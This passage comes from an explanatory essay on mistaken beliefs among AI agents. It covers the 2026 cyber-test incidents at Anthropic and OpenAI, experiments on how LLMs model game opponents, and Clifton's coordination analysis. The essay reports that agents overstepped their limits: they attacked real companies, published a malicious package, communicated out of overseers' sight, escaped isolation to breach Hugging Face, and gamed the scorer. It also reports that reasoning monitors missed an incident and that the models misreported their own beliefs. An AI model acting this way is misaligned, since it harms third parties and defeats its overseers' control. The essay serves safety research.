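Giving a human of this kind more information can even lower the payoff she shares with the assistant. Garber and colleagues note that the assistant could then have an incentive to keep her less informed. They assume that the two have the same payoff, that asking is free, and that they play only once, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two agents that are unsure which game they are in and how rational the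 human is. In some of their cases, an agent becomes more inclined to seek supervision as the human becomes less rational, so how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how much it trusts its overseer.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both developers had overestimated how well they had isolated the tests, and at least some of the agents appear to have been wrong about where they were.

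| Agents | What the developer assumed | What the agents appear to have taken the targets to be | What corrected the developer | What corrected the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No internet access | A real company that was part of the exercise | A review of transcripts in July | Nothing during the runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No internet access | Parts of a simulated internet, by its own account | The same review | Nothing during the run |
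| An internal Anthropic research model | No internet access | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet | The same review | Recognising a real company |
| OpenAI's agents | Isolation, with limited access to software packages | Unclear | An alert, then evidence shared with Hugging Face | Unclear |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes the first three cases. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's system. Each was told in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew this.

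Anthropic's transcripts already contained the evidence that would have corrected the company's view, but nobody had examined them for it until another developer's failure suggested what to look for. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

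### False belief or indifference

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had mostly acted on a false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Mythos 5, for example, published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. It had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and then decided that the internet wasn't real. But a model that didn't much care whether the targets were real could have written and done the same things, so the transcripts alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

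In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had since tried to separate the two explanations by changing the evidence in the transcripts and letting the model continue. If Mythos 5 had acted on a false belief, signs that the internet was real should have changed its actions. At one point shortly before the model committed to its plan, adding such signs raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, with or without the signs.

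Complete indifference doesn't fit the results either. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original route. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. These experiments are limited because they started partway through a transcript in which the model was already pursuing its task, and that seems to matter. A reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

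The model's account of its own belief was also unreliable. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that no operator would read its answer, compared with 13% otherwise. Asked for the chance that its target was real, it gave 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target. If finishing the task is worth 1, the expected harm outweighs the benefit once the harm exceeds 20 at a 5% chance, or 100 at a 1% chance, so a model that lowers its estimate in this way can justify much more dangerous actions.

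Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs of unexpressed doubts, but treated these results as inconclusive. It tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

The other two models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. The model was much less likely to continue when it was given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its error was about permission, so better evidence that the company was real would not have corrected it.

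The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that the internet was a complete replica. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the model itself had judged only 31% that way. Its conclusion was also hard to refute, because a perfect replica would show the same signs as the real internet. Suppose an agent starts out 95% sure that it is in an ordinary simulation, then sees ten independent signs, each certain to appear on the real internet and half as likely in a simulation. The odds go from 19 to 1 in favour of a simulation to about 54 to 1 against. If the alternative is a perfect replica, the same signs don't change the odds at all. The agent can still give such a replica a very low probability from the start, because hardly anyone could build one, and weigh the harm it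 would do if it treated the real internet as a replica.

This model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers later replayed the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. In another experiment, they told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up soon after finding that its original target had gone down. The original instructions had not given it this option, so it may have persisted partly because it thought its overseers wanted it to.

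According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A false belief about internet access is therefore less likely to explain this case. Anthropic has not yet published an analysis of what kind of environment the model thought it was in.

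### What OpenAI and its agents got wrong

OpenAI ran its tests in environments meant to be isolated from the internet, but many of these environments shared an internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began in May to use this service to leave messages for one another. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. In late June, an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. In early July, after the service failed, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing before the leaders responsible for incident response had grasped how much the agents were communicating.

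Each repair fixed a particular fault but left in place the assumption that the agents were isolated. Agents then found another way out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A new alert came on July 19. The next day, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored those files. Each company's records already suggested a connection, and comparing them strengthened the evidence.

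Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Either way, responders had seen agents communicate and get online, but apparently did not consider that the agents might attack another company together.

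OpenAI was also wrong about the tests, some of which could not be solved as intended. It says the agents looked for the solutions online instead. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats.

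These accounts of the motive point to different remedies. Keeping solutions off the internet would discourage agents that are looking for answers, but not agents that already have a way to cheat and are trying to get it past the scorer. From outside, the intrusion looked milder than an ordinary attack. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's analysis as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

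An agent's aim doesn't show what it believed about its surroundings. Agents looking for answers, or for a way past the scorer, might have thought that Hugging Face was part of the test, that it was a real company they were allowed to use, or that they were breaking the rules. The actions OpenAI describes fit all three beliefs. Determining which the agents held would take experiments like the ones Anthropic ran on its transcripts.

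Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave this way. The company had never used a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since built tests that recreate parts of its own and other developers' incidents. In the test based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, its successor Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, did so about 30% of the time.

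Anthropic is cautious about this improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. This result is consistent with a model that would stop if it reached the real internet, but also with one that would call the real internet a simulation and carry on, as Mythos 5 did.

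## What experiments show about AI agents' models of other players

Investigators of the 2026 incidents had to reconstruct what the agents had believed about their surroundings. In a laboratory game, researchers choose the opponent and know its strategy, so they can check directly whether an agent's model of the opponent is correct. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) made this check after every sentence of a model's reasoning.

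### A reciprocator mistaken for a defector

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of thirty rounds each, 50 against each of five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, tit-for-tat (starting with cooperation), and grim trigger, which cooperates until the model defects once and then always defects. The payoffs were the same as earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). The prompt didn't name any of the strategies. It showed the last ten rounds and stated a 70% chance of another round.

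The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions about which of the five strategies the opponent was using and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. The table compares the model's answers before it started reasoning with its answers after it finished.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of the best move, before | Probability of the best move, after |
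|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's play against four opponents but made it much worse against tit-for-tat. With a 70% chance of another round, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns an expected $3/0.3=10$ points, while always defecting earns about 7.3. The 88% against grim trigger is less impressive than it looks, because once the model has defected, its best move is to keep defecting.

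In almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds, the model's final answer about its opponent was wrong. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning. In the tenth round of one game, for example, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to 1 from about sentence 50 of the reasoning to sentence 67, where the model reconsidered one of its earlier defections. By sentence 75, the probability was almost zero.

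The 94.6% figure shows that the model could recognise the right hypothesis, but not how firmly it held it. The question listed tit-for-tat among its options, so the model could pick it without having thought of it in its own reasoning. The model also chose tit-for-tat about half the time before it had reasoned at all, and a guess that keeps changing over dozens of sentences is likely to be right at some point.

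Some of the wrong answers were unavoidable because the model was shown only the last ten rounds. Tit-for-tat's opening cooperation rules out a constant defector, but from round 12 on, that move is no longer in the history shown to the model. If both players have defected for ten rounds, tit-for-tat, a constant defector and a grim player that has already been betrayed would all produce the same visible record, so the model can't tell them apart. But answering "always defects" while a cooperative move by the opponent is still visible is an inference error. In the tenth-round example, the whole history was visible, so the short window can't explain why the model changed its answer.

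The average probability the model assigned to tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. The researchers note that the short history can make opponents indistinguishable, but they don't measure how many of the wrong answers this explains. Running the same games with the full history in the prompt would show how many. Even then, some early doubt would be reasonable, since tit-for-tat, grim trigger and an unconditional cooperator behave alike until the model first defects.

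A single cooperative move would have distinguished tit-for-tat from the other two strategies. By the earlier calculation, such a probe is worthwhile at this continuation rate if the chance of reciprocation is above about 22%. The average was 43%, but in some games the model was fairly sure the other player was using tit-for-tat, and in others it had nearly ruled that out and so had no reason to probe.

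The same mistake appears in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), a study that ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and classic strategies and collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of moves. In one explanation, a Gemini model noted that its opponent had "defected twice and cooperated once", judged it likely to defect again, and defected. The opponent was playing a generous form of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and defects only in reply to a defection, so both of its defections were responses to Gemini's own. This is a single example, chosen as an illustration, but it shows how an agent can treat a reaction to its own behaviour as evidence of the other's character.

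### What the model did when it was right

Against the unconditional cooperator, the average probability the model assigned to the right answer rose from 65% in the first ten rounds to almost 100% in the last ten. Its probability of defecting rose from 60% to 98% over the same period. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23, scoring 5 in each while its partner scored 0.

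The prompt asked what would best serve the model's long-run interest, so the researchers scored defection as the best move against this unconditional cooperator. Defection can be the better choice even when a player is unsure of its opponent's type. If the player thinks its opponent is either an unconditional cooperator or a grim one, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, it gains on average by defecting forever once the probability of an unconditional cooperator reaches about 29%. An overseer who wants agents to treat cooperative partners well therefore can't rely on making the agents' beliefs more accurate.

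The written reasoning may also omit part of what drives a choice. At each position in the text, the researchers listed the twenty words that they estimated the model's internal activity was pushing it towards. In one tit-for-tat round, "exploit" and related words were listed about 600 tokens (words or fragments of words) before any of them appeared in the text. In 74% of rounds, such words were listed but never appeared in the text. However, with twenty candidates at every position in a long text, a word can be listed without mattering much to the decision.

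### From observation to belief to action

An agent with a correct belief may still fail to act on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) separately examined how models form beliefs from observations and how they act on those beliefs. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three settings: repeated two-action games against an opponent with fixed odds of playing each action, a three-player form of poker, and a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. They asked each model for its beliefs and trained a linear probe, a simple statistical predictor, to recover the hidden facts from the model's internal activity just before it acted.

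In four of five comparisons, the probe was closer to the truth than the model's own answer. But both became less accurate when the inference took several steps. In one version of the repeated games, the models had to decide which of two types of opponent they faced. When the prompt stated each type's odds, the probe was right more than 75% of the time for the larger models. When each type's odds differed between two kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%. When the models had to work out each type's odds from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

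The agents' beliefs also responded less well to evidence as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule required. For internal beliefs, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the repeated games. Llama's changes were about the right size at first but later too small. Learners in the theory of self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium apply Bayes' rule correctly however long they play, so poor updating is an additional way for a mistaken belief to last, even when the evidence is good.

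The step from belief to action was weaker still. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have received a higher payoff by playing a best response to the belief the probe recovered. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. One cause was a preference for the letter A. The model often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

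The 95% figure mainly shows that the models earned less than a player who counted the opponent's past moves and best-responded to the count. It doesn't show that the models had hidden insight into their opponents, because a predictor that saw only the history estimated the opponent's odds nearly as well as one that saw the model's internal activity. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

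These results matter because every equilibrium concept discussed so far assumes that players best respond to their beliefs. If an agent doesn't, an observer can't infer its beliefs from its actions, and correcting those beliefs may not improve its choices. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the recovered beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs didn't consistently rise.

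### Being told about an opponent and working it out

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) found, by contrast, that models were good at acting on a belief about other players but often poor at forming one. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with reasoning switched on where the model supported it. It used level-k theory, in which a level-0 player picks a simple default and a player at each higher level best responds to the level below.

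Zhang and Sarkar chose four games in which each level of reasoning up to 9 leads to a different action, so that a player's action reveals how many steps of reasoning it used. Many standard games don't have this property. In one of the four, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, with a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player and a bonus of 8 for asking exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70. A level-1 player asks for 68, which brings $68+24=92$, and a level-2 player asks for 66.

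When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short, though the steps it did take were correct.

In the other condition, the models could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves instead of reading a description. The table gives results for the least noisy moves, from which the opponent's level could be reliably recovered.

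| Game | Right action when told the opponent's level | Right action when inferring it from 30 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

So the models had enough evidence to avoid these failures, which wasn't true of some of their failures against tit-for-tat. They did better when they reasoned about what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek, for example, was right in 21% of such trials and 10% of the others. This correlation doesn't show that the reasoning helped, since the models may reason that way more often in trials they find easier.

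Even here, the models did not always act on their beliefs about the opponent. Against the most sophisticated opponents, they identified the opponent's level almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they requested the level-0 default of 70 when the right request was 50.

Simpler opponents can also defeat models. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (which shares its title with the 2008 work on unawareness), Zheng, Zhou and Wang had six models from 2024 and early 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against two programs with fixed rules. The first program repeated its move after losing, and after winning switched to the move it had just beaten. A player who beats it once can keep winning by repeating the same move. In earlier experiments, people won about 6 more rounds than they lost against this program, while the models on average lost about 6 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 20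 more than it won. But the models did better than people against the second program, which kept a winning move and replaced a losing one with the move that beats it. A model's success against one predictable opponent is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against another.

### What models assume about humans and other AIs

An agent may have expectations about an opponent before seeing any of its moves. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to imagine playing the guessing game described earlier, in which the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Depending on the version of the prompt, the other players were humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you". Each model answered each version 50 times.

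In a game won by guessing closest to two thirds of the average guess, 21 of the 28 models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. These 21 models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against either group of AIs. Guessing 20 against humans is sensible, since students average around 30, but guessing 0 against AIs is less well founded. If all 28 models had played one another using their median guesses against other AI models, the average would have been about 7.8 and the target about 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5. Twelve of the 21 models guessed 0 and would have lost because the others guessed higher than they expected. The older models account for much of the difference, and Kim's models never actually played.

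Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, defined as the ability to adjust one's strategic reasoning to the type of opponent. The behavioural finding is clear, but a model could behave this way without representing itself, just because its training data associate AI with strict logic and people with limited reasoning.

The comparison between guesses against "other AI models" and guesses against models "like you" is more relevant to self-awareness, and the difference is small. The median guess was the same in both cases for 13 of the 21 models, and the average difference was about 1 point, although 20 of the 21 had a lower mean guess against models like themselves. Kim acknowledges that a model already guessing 0 can't go lower, and that the prompt's wording may matter.

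The guesses also suggest that some of these models predict their own copies badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically guessed 7.5 against models like itself, which is the best guess if the copies average 11.25. But copies given the same prompt would typically guess 7.5 too. Eight of the 21 models had a median guess above 0 in this condition, as if they expected their copies to reason less far than they did themselves.

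### What people expect of AI opponents

People make similar assumptions about AIs. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the eleven who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

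GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 actually both guessed 50, but the students' mistake about the models didn't stop them from winning. Any guess below 50 wins against two guesses of 50. Even a guess of 0 wins, because it makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A student who learned only that she had won would have had no reason to change her mind about the models. Students were told what the models had chosen only at the end of the experiment.

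The students always played against people first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Excluding the session that began with this game shrank the gap from 6 points to 4, which was no longer statistically significant. The two models are also long out of date. Kim's results suggest that newer ones would guess about 20 if they thought they were playing people.

A larger experiment separated what people are told about an opponent from how it plays. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran an online auction with 1,395 people in which two players bid for a prize of 100 points. Both players pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. A player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by giving up and only 5 by winning at 105, so the bidding can pass the value of the prize. Each pair played 30 rounds. The opponent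 was a person, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained to play well against them. The experimenters told some participants which type they faced, told others that it was one of two types, and told the rest nothing, but they gave nobody false information.

With the actual opponent held fixed, telling people that it was or might be a human raised the typical price by 6.7 points. Telling them that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 points. Calling it simply "an AI", or an AI trained to imitate humans, had no detectable effect. But prices were about 9 points lower with either AI than with a human opponent, so people responded differently to the descriptions of the two AIs even though the AIs' actual effects on the bidding were almost the same.

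The labels may not have worked by changing beliefs. Most participants guessed that they had faced an AI, and in exploratory analyses the effect of the "human" label didn't depend on whether participants believed it. The labels mainly changed how often people raised their own bid when already ahead. A developer's description of an agent can therefore change how people compete with it, whether or not it changes what they think the agent is.

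### When both players are learning

Most of the opponents in these experiments couldn't learn. In the prisoner's dilemma study, tit-for-tat defected in response to the model's defections but formed no beliefs about the model. Two learning agents could each take the other's defections as evidence of hostility, and experiments with fixed opponents can't measure how often such a pair would keep defecting or return to cooperation. Models did play one another in Sobotka and colleagues' poker and word games, but the researchers measured beliefs about hidden cards, words and identities, not about how the other models would respond to a different move.

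An agent's beliefs about its opponent are harder to check when the opponent is also a language model, because there is no short rule to compare them with. This was the case in the last of Payne and Alloui-Cros' tournaments, which included models from three companies. Researchers could restart the opponent many times from the same point in the game, present it with a move that never occurred in the original game, and compare its replies with the agent's predictions. This would test beliefs off the path of play, which ordinary transcripts can't do.

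*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) has groups of language models play 20 rounds together, with instructions that describe the other players as all AIs, all humans, a mixture, or unknown. When a group is told "all humans", every player is misinformed about every other. This design can show how shared false beliefs affect play, but not whether agents would form those beliefs on their own, because the researchers supply them.

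Pricing algorithms are a clearer case of two learners who are both wrong. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies sellers whose algorithms experiment with prices and ignore competitors' prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells $12-2p+r$ units when it charges $p$ and its rival charges $r$. If both knew this, they would each charge 4 in equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both would charge 6.

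But each algorithm assumes that its sales depend only on its own price, and fits a straight line to its records. What it finds depends on whether the two sellers' price experiments happen to move together:

| The sellers' price experiments | Sales according to the fitted line | Price each seller settles on | Profit each seller makes at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | $16-2p$ | 4 | 32 |
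| Partly in step (correlation 0.5) | $14.4-1.5p$ | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Always in step | $12-p$ | 6 | 36 |

When the sellers run their price experiments at the same time, each raises its price when its rival does, so it loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. It therefore underestimates how much customers care about price and charges more. In the last row, both sellers' models are wrong, yet both fit the data perfectly. Hansen, Misra and Pai found that this can happen when sales respond predictably to price, because similar algorithms then tend to run similar experiments at the same time. When sales are noisier, the algorithms run their experiments at different times and prices end up near the competitive level.

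The algorithms have no agreement and exchange no messages, so an investigator looking for either would find neither. But one seller could discover its mistake by changing its price while its rival kept charging 6. At a price of 4.5, its model predicts sales of 7.5 units and a profit of 33.75, but it would actually sell 9 units and make 40.5.

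## What mutual misperception does to coordination

The two pricing algorithms earned more, at their customers' expense, because both were wrong. But AI agents with mismatched models of each other can also do far worse than well-informed ones, even when their developers want the same outcome.

### Fair agents that collide

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers developers who each deploy an agent to act for them from then on. He treats the choice of an agent as a move in a game between the developers, and argues as follows:

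1. Each agent pursues exactly what its developer values. This sets aside the separate problem of alignment.
2. The developers agree on a welfare function, which scores outcomes by their total benefit, their fairness or some mixture of the two.
3. They want their agents to be in equilibrium, so that no developer would gain by deploying a different one. The agreement then enforces itself.
4. Many combinations of agents are in equilibrium, and several may score equally well on the welfare function.
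5. The agents have private information, for example about their payoffs and capabilities, so each needs a prior about the others. Separately built agents will not start with the same priors by default.

An agent can therefore be a best response to the partner its developer expected and still do badly with the partner it meets.

The fourth premise rests on a standard result about endlessly repeated games. Almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than they could secure alone, because the players can threaten long punishments for breaking the deal. Clifton's example is a lopsided version of Chicken, in which each agent either insists or yields in every round. If only the first agent insists, it gets 5 and the second gets −1. If only the second insists, it gets 2 and the first gets −1.5. If both insist, both do worse than they would by yielding.

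Taking turns is one fair arrangement. It gives the first agent an average of 1.75 a round and the second 0.5. Another is to equalise payoffs. The second agent then insists in 12 of every 19 rounds, and each agent averages about 0.9 a round.

Suppose the first developer builds an agent that takes turns, and the second builds one that equalises payoffs. Over 38 rounds, the first agent insists 19 times and the second 24 times, so they collide at least five times. Each then sees its partner as breaking a fair deal and starts the punishment meant to protect it. The agents also fail to coordinate if each works out the other's rule and adopts it. The first then insists 14 times and the second 19 times, so both yield in at least five rounds.

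A developer could miss this problem in testing. Clifton imagines two teams that each train a population of agents until its members treat one another fairly and none could gain by changing its behavior. Each population would pass any test against its own members, but agents from different populations could still punish each other when they met.

### A threat carried out by mistake

Clifton illustrates the fifth premise with a threat. One agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target. Some threateners have committed to carrying out their threats, and others are bluffing. The target loses $G$ if it gives in and $L$ if the threatener carries out the threat. The target assigns probability $p$ to facing a committed threatener, and $\hat p$ is the threatener's guess at $p$.

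The target gives in if $G<pL$. A committed threatener makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in, that is, if $G<\hat pL$. So the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat when

$$p\;\le\;\frac{G}{L}\;<\;\hat p.$$

With $G=20$ and $L=100$, the dividing line is 20%:

| Target's estimate, $p$ | Threatener's guess at it, $\hat p$ | What a committed threatener does | Result |
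|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Threatens | The target refuses and loses 100 |
| 30% | 10% | Stays quiet | Nothing happens |
| 10% | 10% | Stays quiet | Nothing happens |
| 30% | 30% | Threatens | The target gives in and loses 20 |

In the first row, the threatener also gets its worst outcome, since carrying out the threat harms both agents. Neither agent has reasoned badly. The threatener is wrong only about what the target believes, and it finds out when the target refuses, which is too late if it can't go back on its commitment.

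A shared prior would prevent the case in the first row, but its value would favor one agent over the other. The target keeps its resources if the prior is 10% and loses some of them if it is 30%, so it has a reason to understate its estimate. Suppose the agents agree to average their estimates, and the target's honest estimate is 15% while the other agent's is 35%. If both report honestly, the average is 25% and the target has to give in. If the target reports zero instead, the average falls to 17.5% and it avoids the threat.

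The calculation also assumes that the target learns nothing from the threat itself, which is reasonable only if bluffers threaten as often as committed threateners do. If bluffers threaten a third as often, a target that initially sees a 10% chance that the threatener is committed should raise that to 25% when it hears the threat, and give in.

### Objections and replies

Clifton lists three ways for developers to avoid these failures. They could build a single agent together, agree on a matching set of agents, or agree only on procedures for choosing equilibria and priors in the encounters where conflict would be most destructive. For priors, he suggests agreeing in advance on a measure of how well an estimate fits the data both agents have seen, then having both agents use the estimate that fits best.

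A commenter on the Alignment Forum post objected that developers who could coordinate their agents' priors and equilibria so exactly would in effect be deploying one agent. Another replied that there are good reasons to want many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure and a concentration of power. Developers may also be able to agree on a few things even if they can't settle every situation their agents will face. The objection holds against full coordination, but Clifton's third option requires much less.

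The first commenter also argued that both problems are cases of a more familiar one, in which an agent doesn't know who its partner is. If even one of the two agents knows its partner, the result should be fairly good. Clifton's examples support this. A threatener who knew that the target's estimate was 10% would not make the threat, and an agent that knew its partner's rule in Chicken could adapt to it, as long as the partner didn't adapt at the same time.

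The commenter preferred this description because talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that only work for ideal reasoners. The reply was that the two descriptions suggest different remedies, each of which developers will sometimes need. Developers can coordinate the agents' priors before deployment, or make the agents robust to partners whose priors differ. Relying on the second remedy alone would be risky, because the models in the previous section were poor at inferring their opponents' strategies from past moves.

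Clifton adds in a footnote that agents may disagree about which game they are playing, as well as about probabilities. Agreeing on a prior can't help when the target of a threat has never thought of the threatened action.

### When correcting a mistake does harm

So far, better information would have helped at least one of the players. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) shows how better information can hurt both. If two players know that they are both selfish and know which round is the last, the standard analysis predicts that they never cooperate. They will defect in the last round, so neither has any future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But if there is even a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat, the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays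 below a limit that doesn't depend on the game's length.

In an example with a simpler kind of commitment, the buyer's agent and the seller's agent play 1,000 rounds with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects). Both are selfish, but the buyer's agent assigns a 3% probability to the seller's agent being committed to a grim strategy, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects in every later round.

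Suppose $n$ rounds remain and nobody has defected. If the buyer's agent keeps cooperating until the other defects, it earns $3n$ against a committed partner and at least $n-1$ against a selfish one. If it defects now, cooperation ends and it earns at most $5+(n-1)$. With a probability $p$ of commitment, cooperating is at least as good when

$$3np+(n-1)(1-p)\ge 5+(n-1),\qquad\text{that is, when } p(2n+1)\ge5.$$

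At 3%, this holds as long as at least 83 rounds remain. The seller's agent can work this out too. If it defects early, it gains 2 once but loses 2 in every later round in which both would have cooperated, so it imitates a committed agent. Both therefore cooperate for at least the first 917 rounds, and each earns 2,751 from those rounds.

Now suppose an auditor publishes a correct report that the seller's agent is selfish. The probability that the buyer's agent assigns to this rises from 97% to 100%, and both agents know it. Each then earns 1,000 from the whole game, over 1,800 less than it would have earned if the 3% error had remained.

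But the damage comes from making the correction public. If the buyer's agent learned the truth privately, it would know that the seller's agent still expected cooperation and would keep imitating a committed agent. The buyer's agent would then have good reason to keep cooperating until near the end. As in Feinberg's ten-round game, cooperation can survive because a player misjudges what the other knows.

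The result depends on a known last round and on agents that reason backwards from it through hundreds of rounds. In an open-ended relationship, two agents that know each other to be selfish can still cooperate if they care enough about the future. A true report can also help cooperation. If the seller's agent really were committed and an auditor could prove it, the buyer's agent would cooperate until the last round.

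Accuracy can also remove a reason for restraint, as when the DeepSeek model in the previous section recognised an unconditional cooperator and exploited it.

### Who has a reason to speak up

In Schipper's second example, the principal wanted to tell the agent about the opportunity he couldn't see, because both would have gained, but she had no way to tell him. Often, though, a player could correct another's misperception but would be worse off for doing so.

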